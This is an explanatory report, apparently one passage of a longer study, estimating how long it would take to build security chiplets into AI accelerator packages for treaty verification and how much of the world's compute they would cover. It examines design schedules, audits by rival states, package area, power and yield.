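# How soon security chiplets could be built into AI accelerators, and how much of the world's compute they would cover

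## What is a security chiplet, and why does its arrival date matter to a treaty?

A security chiplet is a small, separate piece of silicon that would sit in the same package as an AI accelerator's processors and report or check what the accelerator does. Accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed using security chiplets to enforce export controls and, more ambitiously, to verify a treaty on AI. Two governments that distrust each other could agree, for instance, to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Each would then need a way to tell whether the other kept to the cap.

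*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who miss a deal both would prefer because neither can check the other. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements possible and helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Computation is harder to observe than missiles. Satellites and spies can show a rival the broad shape of a country's computing and power infrastructure, but they give no reliable detail about what runs inside. Harack and colleagues therefore centre verification on the chips, which are physical and easier to control than data or algorithms. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

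One proposed scheme needs no new die in the accelerator. It relies on purpose-built verification hardware elsewhere in the data centre, and on both sides having checked a data centre. A security chiplet is one of several other routes, and its advantage is that it sits inside the accelerator package. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that methods that work from outside the chip have to infer its behaviour, which leaves room for error and evasion.

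### Inside an accelerator package

An AI chip is usually an assembly of several pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece is called a die, and a chiplet is a die designed to work with others in the same package. Chipmaking machines can print only about 800 square millimetres in one exposure, an area known as the reticle limit, so vendors who want more arithmetic circuitry than fits on one die place two or more side by side. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to these compute dies and hold the model while the accelerator works on it.

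The interposer is a finely wired layer that sits under the dies and the memory and connects them. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site, its wires are only a few microns apart, it provides thousands of parallel connections between processor and memory, and its vertical channels carry power and signals down to the substrate, the coarser base beneath it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has made packages of this type in volume since 2012 under the name CoWoS. In one current version, small silicon bridges link a processor to another processor, to its memory or to a chiplet, according to TSMC's *CoWoS* page.

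Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU, shows how varied the contents of a chip package have become. NVIDIA describes two compute dies at the reticle limit, a fast link between them and up to 288 gigabytes of memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, NVIDIA has also moved the input and output circuits into their own chiplets. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) interprets photographs as supporting this, and takes the small dies to be made with an older manufacturing process. A security chiplet would be one more small die in such a package.

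### What the extra die would do

The fullest account of such a device comes from a set of 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the reports, which build on a concept by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. A "guarantee processor" can access the data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator, and a secure enclosure around both reacts to tampering by wiping the secret keys. Owners could use the processor purely to prove things about their own computing. Alternatively, its firmware could enforce rules, which a quorum of states might control. A companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers three places for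 the guarantee processor: a standalone chiplet in future accelerators, a section of an existing die, or a plug-in device for servers already in use. A security chiplet would thus supply the guarantee processor but not the secure enclosure, so the protection against tampering would still have to come from elsewhere.

A security chiplet's most basic job is to hold a secret key. The chiplet uses the key to sign statements, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from that particular chiplet and that nobody altered it on the way. A signed report on the state of a device is called an attestation, and it might cover only the firmware the accelerator loaded when it started. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a hardened security module that also blocks the chip unless its firmware and, where applicable,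 its operating licence are up to date.

A limit on training also requires measurement. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above a certain number of arithmetic operations. The security die in each accelerator would count the operations done for the run, the dies would exchange authenticated totals, and the data centre would release a single signed claim that the model took fewer operations than the limit. The other state would not learn the exact total or anything about the model. The die could base its count on sources such as the accelerator's performance counters, instructions, memory contents, network traffic and power draw. Petrie and Aarne single out power draw as difficult to falsify without physically changing the hardware. The die could also repeat a sample of the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that rechecking the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on NVIDIA's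 Blackwell GPU would take about 1/192 of that GPU's computing power.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a security chiplet receives only the information that the package's internal network delivers to it, so a malicious neighbour can act where the chiplet has no connection. Its concern is commercial packages with parts from many vendors, but the objection is at least as strong for a treaty, where the suspect part may be the accelerator itself. A security chiplet that relied on the accelerator's own counters would sign whatever figures those counters supplied.

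Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that sits on the data path so that everything entering the accelerator must pass through it. An NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of its generation, moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 to neighbouring GPUs, and 128 over the slower connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take roughly 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power, respectively. A modest die could plausibly guard the connections to other GPUs and the network, but guarding the memory path would take a much more capable one.

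### Why a separate die

Much of this could be built into the compute die, which would be the better place for it if physical security were the only concern. Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker would find it harder to alter signals that never leave one piece of silicon, and harder to divert parts from the factory before the security hardware goes in.

The argument for a separate die is that governments would not have to trust its maker as much. A compute die holds more than a hundred billion transistors and its vendor's most valuable secrets, so no vendor is likely to open the whole design to a rival government. A guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler, and its designers could publish its design without revealing anything about the accelerator. Inspectors from both sides could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen samples. Petrie and Aarne mention a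 compromise, a self-contained block within the compute die whose design is open to audit, but the vendor would still control the silicon around it.

A separate die could also come from a different company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the verifying state's distrust of chip designers and manufacturers as one obstacle to relying on chips' security features, particularly for verification between the United States and China. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each, and accepting the majority result. That would depart from current practice. Williams and colleagues observe that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in today's packages and a second company manufactures them.

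Even if the security die is made separately, a compromised factory could compromise it too. Williams and colleagues propose moving the monitoring circuits into the interposer and having a trusted domestic plant make it with older, cheaper technology. They report an average performance loss of about 4% on a 64-core processor. This approach is harder to use in a treaty, because a plant that is domestic for one party is foreign to the other. The security die could also have a design flaw. Firmware updates can repair some faults, but a die inside a sealed package is hard to replace, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

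### Two delays

A treaty that relies on security chiplets faces two delays. The first, the lead time, runs from the decision date, the day a vendor begins funded work on a security chiplet for a named product, to the first volume shipments of a package that contains one. The second lasts until the new packages provide more compute than the accelerators customers already own. The lead time depends on engineering, but the second delay depends on sales and retirements, which a vendor can do little to speed up by finishing its design early.

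To illustrate the second delay, suppose the world has 100 accelerators, none with a security chiplet, on the day the first covered product ships. If customers then add 50 covered chips of the same speed each year and retire nothing, coverage, the covered share of the whole fleet, reaches 33% after one year, 50% after two, and 60% after three, when 150 of the 250 chips are covered. If sales instead double to 100 in the second year, coverage reaches 60% a year sooner.

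A delay in designing the security chiplet also lengthens the time needed to displace older chips, because vendors keep selling uncovered chips in the meantime. If the design slips by a year and customers buy 50 more of the old kind, the legacy fleet grows from 100 to 150, and 150 covered chips make up only 50% of the total instead of 60%. Published estimates differ partly in whether they separate the two delays. Petrie and Aarne give one to four years for design and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for displacing older chips, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a single range of two to five years for both. Retrofits, which are verification measures added to chips or servers after manufacture, could cover part of the gap.

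### Measuring coverage by computing power

The fleet of 100 and 150 assumed that all chips are equally fast, which is never true across generations. A better measure weights each chip by its speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Coverage is then a ratio:

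coverage = H100e of working accelerators with a working security chiplet ÷ H100e of all working accelerators

Coverage can differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured by the number of chips or by their combined speed. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at roughly 3.5 times that of the Blackwell GPU before it. If the 100 old chips in the invented fleet were Blackwells and the 150 covered ones were Rubins, coverage would be 525 parts in 625, or 84%, by speed, compared with 60% by chip count. About 29 Rubins would match the combined speed of the 100 Blackwells. If a vendor instead put its first security chiplet into a minor product half as fast as the chips already installed, 150 of them would give only 43% coverage by speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of each chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew by about 1.6 times a year, about as fast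 as the number of chips.

Peak 8-bit speed is also an imperfect measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. For that kind of work, H100e understates what the newest chips add. If a fleet's newest chips carried security chiplets, the chiplets would therefore cover more of its capacity for that work than the ratio implies.

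Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative capacity of AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100e, so even 95% coverage would leave more than 750,000 H100e without security chiplets. A treaty partner would mainly care whether one government could gather that uncovered compute in one place.

### Where the idea stands

No vendor is known to have announced an accelerator with a die meant for treaty verification. NVIDIA's July 2026 description of Rubin includes confidential computing, which encrypts customers' data and code while the chip works on them, but no separate security die. CNAS noted in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the functions its proposal needed, but that their makers had not typically designed them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution measurements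 of an accelerator's power draw from outside the package, so it is still far from a die built into the package.

Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that flexHEG hardware would probably have to be in large-scale use by 2027 to reach its full potential, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and AI development after 2030 might still run on the same machines. No vendor is known to have begun funded work on a security chiplet, so any forecast of its arrival date has to assume when that work will start.

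## How long does it take to get a new die into a shipping accelerator package?

Once a vendor begins funded work on a security chiplet, the lead time depends largely on existing chip development schedules, because a package ships only when every die in it is ready. Chip companies say little about those schedules. The best public figures come from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who has given at least three estimates over seven years of how long a TPU project takes.

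Dean's estimate of the time from starting a chip design to having finished parts in a data centre has barely changed since 2019, although accelerators have become far more complicated. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) wrote that this often took 18 to 24 months. In late 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that roughly 18 months pass between the decision to build a chip and the hand-over to TSMC, which then needs about four months to make it. In early 2026, in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he said that a design started then might take two years to reach a data centre.

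Other vendors may need more than two years. Google has long built TPUs mainly for its own data centres, whereas NVIDIA and AMD must also satisfy outside customers before they can sell in volume. NVIDIA does not publish its engineering timelines, but Petrie and Aarne cite sources that say a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) says only that significant changes to an accelerator could take several years to reach production.

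### From the plan to tape-out

A project begins with the architecture, when engineers decide how many dies the package will hold, how much memory and networking it will have, and how the parts connect. Dean describes this as partly a forecasting exercise, since the chip has to suit the computations people will want to run two to six years later. A security chiplet has to be on the list of dies by the end of this stage.

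Engineers then write the logic in a language that describes circuits, arrange the circuits on the silicon, and simulate them to find mistakes while fixing them is still cheap. This checking is called verification, and it is unrelated to treaty verification. Dean told Patel that design takes 12 to 18 months and about 150 people. Vendors do not publish a breakdown of that time, but six months for the architecture and six to twelve for logic design and verification would fit his total.

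The design freeze falls between the two. Dean explained in 2019 that engineers cannot keep the layout open because large teams refine the placement of the circuits step by step, and a radically different layout would wreck the schedule once the high-level design is done. The freeze is the first hard deadline for a security chiplet. By then, the teams designing the compute die and the security die must agree on where the connecting wires leave the compute die, how many there are, what signals and voltages they carry, and which die starts first when the power comes on. The security die's logic can keep changing for months afterwards, as long as it still fits that agreement.

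At tape-out, the vendor sends the finished design to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip, and starts the first wafers.

### From first silicon to a running server

Dean estimated that fabrication takes three to five months for the most advanced processes, and said the time was growing because newer chips have more layers of metal wiring. A security die could use an older process, so it would probably take closer to three months. Engineers then spend some weeks testing whether the first chips work.

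Vendors sometimes have to change a die that already works, as NVIDIA did with its Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA unveiled Blackwell in March 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that shipments would start in the second quarter, according to Quartz. In August, The Next Platform (2024) quoted NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the company had shipped customer samples in the second fiscal quarter, had changed the GPU's mask to improve production yield (the share of manufactured parts that work), and would begin the production ramp in the fourth fiscal quarter, which ran from November to January. Huang said that the change did not alter what the chip did.

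Sources differ on how long a delay this caused. CRN's *Nvidia*, published the same week, cites press reports of a delay of three months or more, including one that said the first Blackwell design would arrive in the fourth quarter instead of the third. Fortune (2024) noted that NVIDIA's new date was still within the period it had announced, though near its end. A delay of about one quarter is a fair reading. By October Huang had accepted full blame. TechCentral quotes him telling reporters that the chip was functional but that a design flaw had made the yield low.

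That fault was mild, the chip already worked, and the company had priority access to TSMC's engineers. A security die that leaked its secret key would have a functional fault that better yield could not fix, so no treaty partner would accept it. Suppose that finding and fixing such a fault takes two months. Manufacturing the corrected die would then take another three months for a security die on an older process, or four for a compute die, so the whole correction would take five or six months.

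Package qualification comes next. The vendor assembles complete packages, runs them hot for long periods, and repeatedly heats and cools them to see whether the joints between the dies survive. One customary test lasts 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and must be repeated if the package fails. Two dies that each pass alone can still fail together, because the compute die heats its neighbour, bends the package slightly and disturbs the power supply. Attaching the security die could also lower yield. If it spoiled 1% of packages, a vendor making a million accelerators would throw away 10,000 of them, along with their memory.

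Rubin's schedule gives a rough measure of the time from tape-out to volume shipments. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August 2025, Kress said that the platform's chips were "in fab", which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* took to mean that TSMC was already making them. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) places the first production shipments in the quarter that ended in late July 2026, eight to eleven months after Kress spoke. Tape-out came somewhat earlier, so a year is a reasonable estimate.

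"Full production" is a vaguer marker than shipments and harder to date. Huang declared Rubin in full production in early June, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*, and NVIDIA (2026) used the same phrase in late August. But Verdict, reporting the August results, wrote that the platform was still "ramping into full production".

Server integration can overlap with these steps, since engineers can prepare boards, cooling and software while the factory makes the chips. According to Verdict, Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other customers by late August, at most four months after the first production shipments. Integration is even faster when the new package fits the old server. In Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Confirms Rubin Chips Already In Fab*, Kress describes factories switching between two Blackwell rack models in a few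 weeks in the summer of 2025, because they shared an architecture and a footprint. A security chiplet that leaves the outside of the package unchanged should get the same benefit.

### Several generations in design at once

NVIDIA and AMD both promise a new accelerator every year, but designing a chip takes longer than that, so a vendor could not add a security die within a year of deciding to. Yearly releases are possible because the development of successive chips overlaps. A company that releases one chip a year and needs two years to develop each has two in progress at any moment, and one that needs three years has three.

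Public announcements show the overlap between accelerator generations. King and Savov (2024) reported in June that NVIDIA planned to upgrade its accelerators every year and would launch Rubin in 2026. At the time, NVIDIA was earning its money from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and had not yet begun Blackwell's production ramp. AMD (2025) previewed a rack of its next-generation MI400 GPUs while customers were still installing the MI350 series. Later that year, AMD (2025) scheduled the MI400 rack for the third quarter of 2026 and a successor with MI500 GPUs for 2027.

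Dean told the Latent Space hosts that if Google's current chip is TPU N, an interesting new hardware idea usually goes into TPU N+2. Engineers can sometimes fit a small change into N+1, but a bigger one has to enter earlier in the design process. An extra die with its own place in the package is a bigger change, so a vendor that decided today to add one would probably be too late for its next product.

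The delay also depends on when in the year the decision is made. If a vendor freezes one design every twelve months, a decision made just before the freeze can apply to that product, provided the interface is ready, but a decision made a week later can't take effect until the next freeze, almost a year away. For decisions made at random times, the average wait is six months. Vendors can plan around their own freezes, but governments negotiating a treaty are unlikely to.

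### Why export variants mislead

NVIDIA has sometimes changed a product much faster than this. In late August 2022 US officials told the company that it would need a licence to sell its A100 GPU to China. By early November, about ten weeks later, it was offering a compliant substitute, the A800, which was essentially an A100 whose links to other GPUs ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

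The A800 is a poor measure of what a vendor can do under government pressure, because NVIDIA met the rule by restricting a die that it already made in volume. Vendors routinely switch off parts of finished dies to sell those with small defects, and the same techniques let them lower a chip's speed. The A800 needed no new die, interface, or package arrangement. Even a restricted product can take longer when more of it changes. Washington tightened its rules in October 2023, and the H20, the main NVIDIA chip that followed, began its ramp only in the spring of 2024.

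The compute die has to recognise and communicate with a security chiplet, so the export variants are a poor guide to how long it would take to add one. They are a better guide to how quickly a vendor could change an accelerator's firmware.

### Which steps can run side by side

A vendor could save a good deal of time by designing the security die and the compute die in parallel. The table lists the steps and the durations used in the estimates below. Durations marked as assumed are not based on published figures.

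| Step | Duration | Basis | Can the two dies proceed in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 6 months | Assumed share of the design time Dean gave Patel | Yes, with one agreed interface |
| Design freeze | A single date | Dean's remarks on layout | No, the deadline is shared |
| Logic design and verification | 6 to 12 months | Remainder of the same design time | Yes |
| Tape-out and first silicon | 3 to 5 months | Patel | Yes |
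| Correction and second tape-out | About 3 months for Blackwell's yield; 5 to 6 for a functional fault | CRN; assumed | Yes, if testing each die alone reveals the fault |
| Joint package qualification | 5 months | Assumed | No, it needs both dies |
| Volume production to first shipments | 3 months | Assumed, checked against Rubin | No |
| Server integration | Up to 4 months after shipments | Verdict | Mostly done beforehand |

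Engineers can do some of the joint work before the real dies arrive. They can load both designs into an emulator, a machine that imitates circuits before they are made, and check that the two exchange messages correctly. They can also build trial packages with dummy dies of the right size and heat output. Neither method fully reproduces the electrical behaviour of the real parts, so final qualification has to wait until both dies are back from the fab.

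### Three starting points

The lead time is set by the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Shortening a step outside that chain does not bring the shipping date forward. Which steps are on the critical path depends on what the vendor already has when it decides to add the die. The figures below leave out corrections, audits and the wait for a suitable product, which come afterwards.

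**A proven security die and a standard interface.** Suppose that a working security die already exists, and that the compute die already has a free port following a standard such as UCIe, an open specification for links between chiplets. The vendor spends three months settling the contract and the package layout, and four designing and making an interposer with room for the new die. Five months of joint qualification and three of volume production follow:

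3 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 15 months

The package may not have room for the die, and the compute die may not have spare connections. Even if they do, a port built for general use would leave the security die with the blind spots that Williams and colleagues describe.

**A new security die on an existing interface.** Here the die does not exist yet. A small die on an older process might need 12 months of design, the low end of Dean's range, then three in the factory and two of testing by itself. The interposer can be ready by then, so only the joint steps remain:

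12 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 25 months

**A new security die that needs changes in the compute die.** If the die is to act as an interlock, with traffic passing through it, the compute die has to change as well. Its design takes 18 months and its time in the factory four:

18 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 30 months

In this last case, the security die is ready after 17 months (12 + 3 + 2) and the compute die arrives after 22, so the compute die determines the schedule. The security team has five months to spare, just enough for one functional correction of its die.

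Changing the compute die adds only five months to the schedule, provided that work on both dies starts at the same time. Starting with a finished security die saves ten months, so designing and testing it before any treaty exists would bring the date forward more than leaving the compute die unchanged. The 30-month total falls between Dean's two years and the three years that Petrie and Aarne report, although one correction to the compute die would raise it to 36 months.

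### Approval by auditors from rival states

A commercial vendor ships a new die once it passes the vendor's own tests. A treaty partner would also want its auditors to approve the security die. Nobody has yet done such an audit for an AI accelerator, so how long it would take is the least certain part of the estimate.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic hardware, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified. They doubt that anyone could prove this for every component under every condition, and would start with the parts most critical to security. They don't estimate how long either method would take. They also note that growing complexity makes it harder for defenders to find malicious circuits hidden in a chip, which favours a small, simple die.

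The auditors would have to approve the design before tape-out, or the factory might make masks for a design they later reject. They would then have to compare randomly chosen dies from the production wafers with the approved design, because a dishonest maker could supply clean early engineering samples and change the dies it made afterwards. They would have to do this before assembly, because a sealed package hides the die.

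If the two states cooperate, their auditors can follow the design during development. The design audit takes six months, half of which overlap with the end of logic design, and auditing the finished silicon takes another three. For a new die on an existing interface, each audit adds three months, raising the lead time from 25 months to 31. If the new die requires changes to the compute die, the design audit fits into the security team's spare months, so the lead time rises only from 30 months to 33. With a proven die, the design audit can run while the vendor prepares the interposer, and the lead time rises from 15 months to 18.

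Suppose the auditors begin only when the design is complete, and need 12 months to audit the design and six to audit the silicon. The table compares the results, assuming the vendor builds no test packages until the auditors have approved the design. The column with a correction allows three months to remake the interposer in the first case, five to remake the security die in the second, and six to remake the compute die in the third.

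| Starting point | No audit | Cooperative audit | Cooperative audit and one correction | Slow audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven die, standard interface | 15 months | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| New die, existing interface | 25 | 31 | 36 | 43 |
| New die, changes in the compute die | 30 | 33 | 39 | 43 |

If the audit is slow, the last two starting points take equally long, because the compute die has to wait for the security die. Leaving the compute die unchanged then saves the vendor no time.

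Neither audit covers the compute die. If the vendor adds circuits to that die to support the security chiplet, it would have to let the auditors inspect them or ask the other state to trust them without inspection. The 33 months in the table optimistically assume that settling this takes no extra time. A finished product tends not to speed up government approval. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, when NVIDIA had already been selling the chip for about a year, and according to NVIDIA the government did not start reviewing applications until late July.

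All these figures also assume that a product is ready for the die as soon as the die is finished. With one release a year, the wait is between zero and twelve months. Adding the average of six months to the cooperative-audit column gives about 24 months for a proven die, 37 for a new die on an existing interface, and 39 if the compute die must change. A mid-generation refresh might shorten the wait in the first two cases, since the compute die stays the same. On an annual schedule, a correction may cause no delay if the die was early, or a full year's delay if it makes the package miss its launch.

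### What could shorten the path

AI is already speeding up parts of chip design. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes NVCell, a tool that lays out the small standard building blocks of a circuit. Running overnight on one GPU, it does a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. Dean told Patel he hopes that a few people with a largely automated search might one day do what now takes 150. Manufacturing would then take up most of the schedule, and designers would have to look only six to nine months ahead.

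Even if design took no time, a new security die would still spend three months in the factory, two in testing, five in joint qualification and three in volume production, or 13 months in total. A compute die started at the same time would come back from the factory in four months, before the security die had finished its tests, so changing the compute die too would add no time. Faster design would hardly help a proven die, because that die already exists. Automated checking might also shorten the design audit, provided each state trusted its own tools, but somebody would still have to take sample dies apart.

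A cheaper step, which a vendor could take much earlier, is to reserve a port for a security die in a compute die it is already designing, and decide later whether to use it. Dean said that Google sometimes puts speculative features into a TPU when they take up little area, and accepts the small waste if nobody ends up using them. A vendor that would otherwise have to change its compute die to add a security die would then face the 25-month path, or the 15-month path if someone had already finished the security die. The port's size would limit what the security die could do. A narrow connection to the start-up circuits would let it check firmware and sign reports, but architects would have to plan the compute die around an interlock on the memory path from the beginning.

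## Is there room in the package for another die?

A reserved port is useful only if the package also has room for the die that connects to it. Accelerator packages have grown quickly, but vendors fill the added space with compute dies and memory. Besides space, a new die needs power, cooling, a stretch of edge beside its neighbours, and a place in the assembly and testing schedule. How much it needs depends mainly on its job, ranging from a little for a die that signs reports over a slow side link to a lot for one that carries the accelerator's data.

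The estimates below assume a hypothetical 10 mm² security die, about 3.2 mm on each side, on an interposer with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit.

### Area

The industry measures interposers in multiples of the reticle limit, which is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. TSMC (2026) announced in April that it was producing 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages, about 4,700 mm², and planned a 14-reticle version, about 12,000 mm², for 2028. Tom's Hardware also lists a 9.5-reticle version for 2027.

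The 10 mm² die would cover 0.21% of a 5.5-reticle interposer. With half a millimetre of clearance on every side, it would take up 17 mm², or 0.37%.

Larger interposers do not necessarily have more free space. TSMC describes the 14-reticle version as holding about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. Ten dies of 800 mm² would take up 8,000 of the interposer's 12,000 mm², leaving 200 mm² for each memory stack and the gaps around it. A vendor could still find 17 mm² for another die there if it planned for the die before the design freeze.

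Some accelerators have less spare room. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年* summarises a September 2026 comparison of packaging methods by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The older method, CoWoS-S, uses a silicon interposer with room for two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and TrendForce considers it close to its physical size limit. NVIDIA and AMD have moved to CoWoS-L, which uses silicon bridges and allows a larger interposer. TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt it in 2027.

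Very large interposers cause mechanical problems. NVIDIA reportedly cancelled Rubin Ultra, a planned four-die accelerator, in mid-2026 over "manufacturing execution concerns" (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). The columnist Yusuke Ohara, citing unnamed sources, writes in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相！* (2026) that the 9.5-reticle interposer bent in several directions, that dies and wiring peeled apart, and that two rounds of prototypes failed to work. A 10 mm² die would hardly cause such bending. But a vendor struggling to make its largest interposer flat has little reason to rearrange it for a treaty, so a package one size below the largest is a better candidate.

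### Edge and contacts

Wires that carry heavy traffic usually leave a die along its edge, which chip designers call the shoreline, and memory takes up most of that edge. If two compute dies of 26 by 33 mm meet along a short side and memory stacks line their long sides, two short sides remain, 52 mm in all, for the links to other GPUs, the CPU and the network. A square 10 mm² die placed there would take up 3.2 mm, or 6%, and in a package like Rubin's it would compete for that space with the input/output chiplets.

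A slow side link largely avoids this competition, because its few wires can run some distance through the interposer to a die in a corner. Each die sits on tiny solder contacts called bumps, and a 10 mm² die has room for about 4,000 if they are 0.05 mm apart. A side link might use 40 bumps for signals, and most of the rest could supply power. The die would need no new pins on the outside of the package if it sent its reports over the accelerator's existing PCIe connection, the standard link to the host computer. A separate line that the accelerator could not block might need ten more pins.

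A side link of 1 gigabyte a second would be more than enough for reading counters and sending signed statements. But copying Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory over it would take almost five minutes, and the contents would change in the meantime. To check a snapshot of the memory, the security die would have to rely on the accelerator to pause and report the memory's contents accurately.

The security die's area also limits how much arithmetic it can recheck. Blackwell has 192 processing blocks on roughly 1,600 mm² of compute silicon, or about 8 mm² per block, including shared circuits. Circuits able to repeat one block's work would therefore fill most of a 10 mm² security die, even on the same advanced process. On an older process with half the density, they would need about 17 mm².

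### Sitting in the data path

Petrie and Aarne estimate an interlock's encryption work by counting operations per byte. The AES-256 cipher takes roughly 50 operations per byte (14 rounds of about four operations each), and checking that nobody has altered the data takes another 25. At 75 operations per byte, the 3,000 gigabytes a second that an H100 exchanges with its memory would require 225 trillion operations a second, about 11% of the 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second that the H100 can perform. The same method gives 3% for NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, and 0.5% for PCIe.

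Newer accelerators move far more data. The table applies the same 75 operations per byte to the speeds NVIDIA gives for Rubin, and expresses the work as a share of one H100. The last column assumes a millimetre of die edge can carry 1,000 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. An interlock needs that length on two sides, one facing the accelerator and one facing away.

| Connection | H100, GB/s | Rubin, GB/s | Encrypting Rubin's traffic, as a share of one H100 | Edge needed on each side |
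|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 | 22,000 | 83% | 22 mm |
| Other GPUs (NVLink) | 900 | 3,600 | 14% | 3.6 mm |
| CPU (NVLink-C2C) | – | 1,800 | 7% | 1.8 mm |
| Host (PCIe) | 128 | 256 | 1% | 0.3 mm |

A square 10 mm² die is 3.2 mm wide. It could easily guard the PCIe connection, and if it were slightly oblong, it could just fit the NVLink traffic. The memory traffic would need a die seven times as wide, or several dies spread around the package. If denser links doubled the capacity of each millimetre of die edge, the memory traffic would still need a die 11 mm wide.

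Heat rules out more designs. Petrie and Aarne treat their percentages as shares of both power and computing capacity, and they put the heat output of an NVIDIA B200, a Blackwell GPU, at up to 1,200 watts. If a 1,200-watt accelerator had the H100's ratio of traffic to arithmetic, encryption would draw about 132 watts for memory, 36 for NVLink and 6 for PCIe. The B200's compute dies give off about 0.75 watts per square millimetre, if all the heat comes from them. At that density, encryption would need 176 mm² of silicon for memory (almost 4% of the interposer), 48 mm² for NVLink and 8 mm² for PCIe.

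These figures are probably too high for a well-designed interlock, because they assume general arithmetic circuits do the encryption, and dedicated cipher circuits should need much less power. Petrie and Aarne also propose skipping encryption and authenticating only a random sample of the traffic, which would use a small fraction of the power. All the traffic would still have to pass through the die, so the edge requirement would stay the same. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could read a buffer on the data path instead of carrying the data itself. That buffer would be part of the vendor's silicon, so the other state would have to trust that it held a true copy.

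By comparison, a side-link die that drew 2 watts would add less than 0.2% to a 1,200-watt accelerator.

### What UCIe supplies

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) covers the physical connection between dies and the formats in which they exchange data, some of which can carry established protocols such as PCIe. It also has a management protocol for start-up, power, error reporting and security services, according to a white paper by AMD (2024). A security die with a UCIe port could in principle fit accelerators from several vendors, though it would still have the blind spots of a general-purpose port.

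Vendors still prefer their own links between their own dies. HWCooling reports that NVIDIA joins Rubin's two compute dies with a private link called NV-HBI. AMD wrote that its own chiplets use a mix of standard and private interfaces, and that dies from outside companies require standard ones. It planned to accept outside input/output dies over UCIe 1.1 or 2.0 as an interim step, then expand support as the specification matured. It also offered to combine an outside company's circuits with AMD's communication technology, which would tie a security die to a single vendor. Neither account mentions a spare UCIe port on a shipping accelerator, so the 15-month path, which depends on one, is an optimistic case for a first product.

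AMD's scheme would also give the vendor's hardware control over a treaty die. One chiplet, which AMD calls the anchor, manages power and errors for the whole package, serves as its root of trust, and can isolate another chiplet that malfunctions. Unless the treaty treated missing reports as grounds for an inspection, the vendor's government could disable the treaty die and blame a fault.

### Yield and the cost of scrap

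Each additional die adds another chance that packaging will fail. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the B200's memory costs about $2,900, its packaging $1,100 and its logic dies $900. The factory cannot recover the logic dies or the memory when packaging fails, so each failure costs roughly $4,900, most of it for memory.

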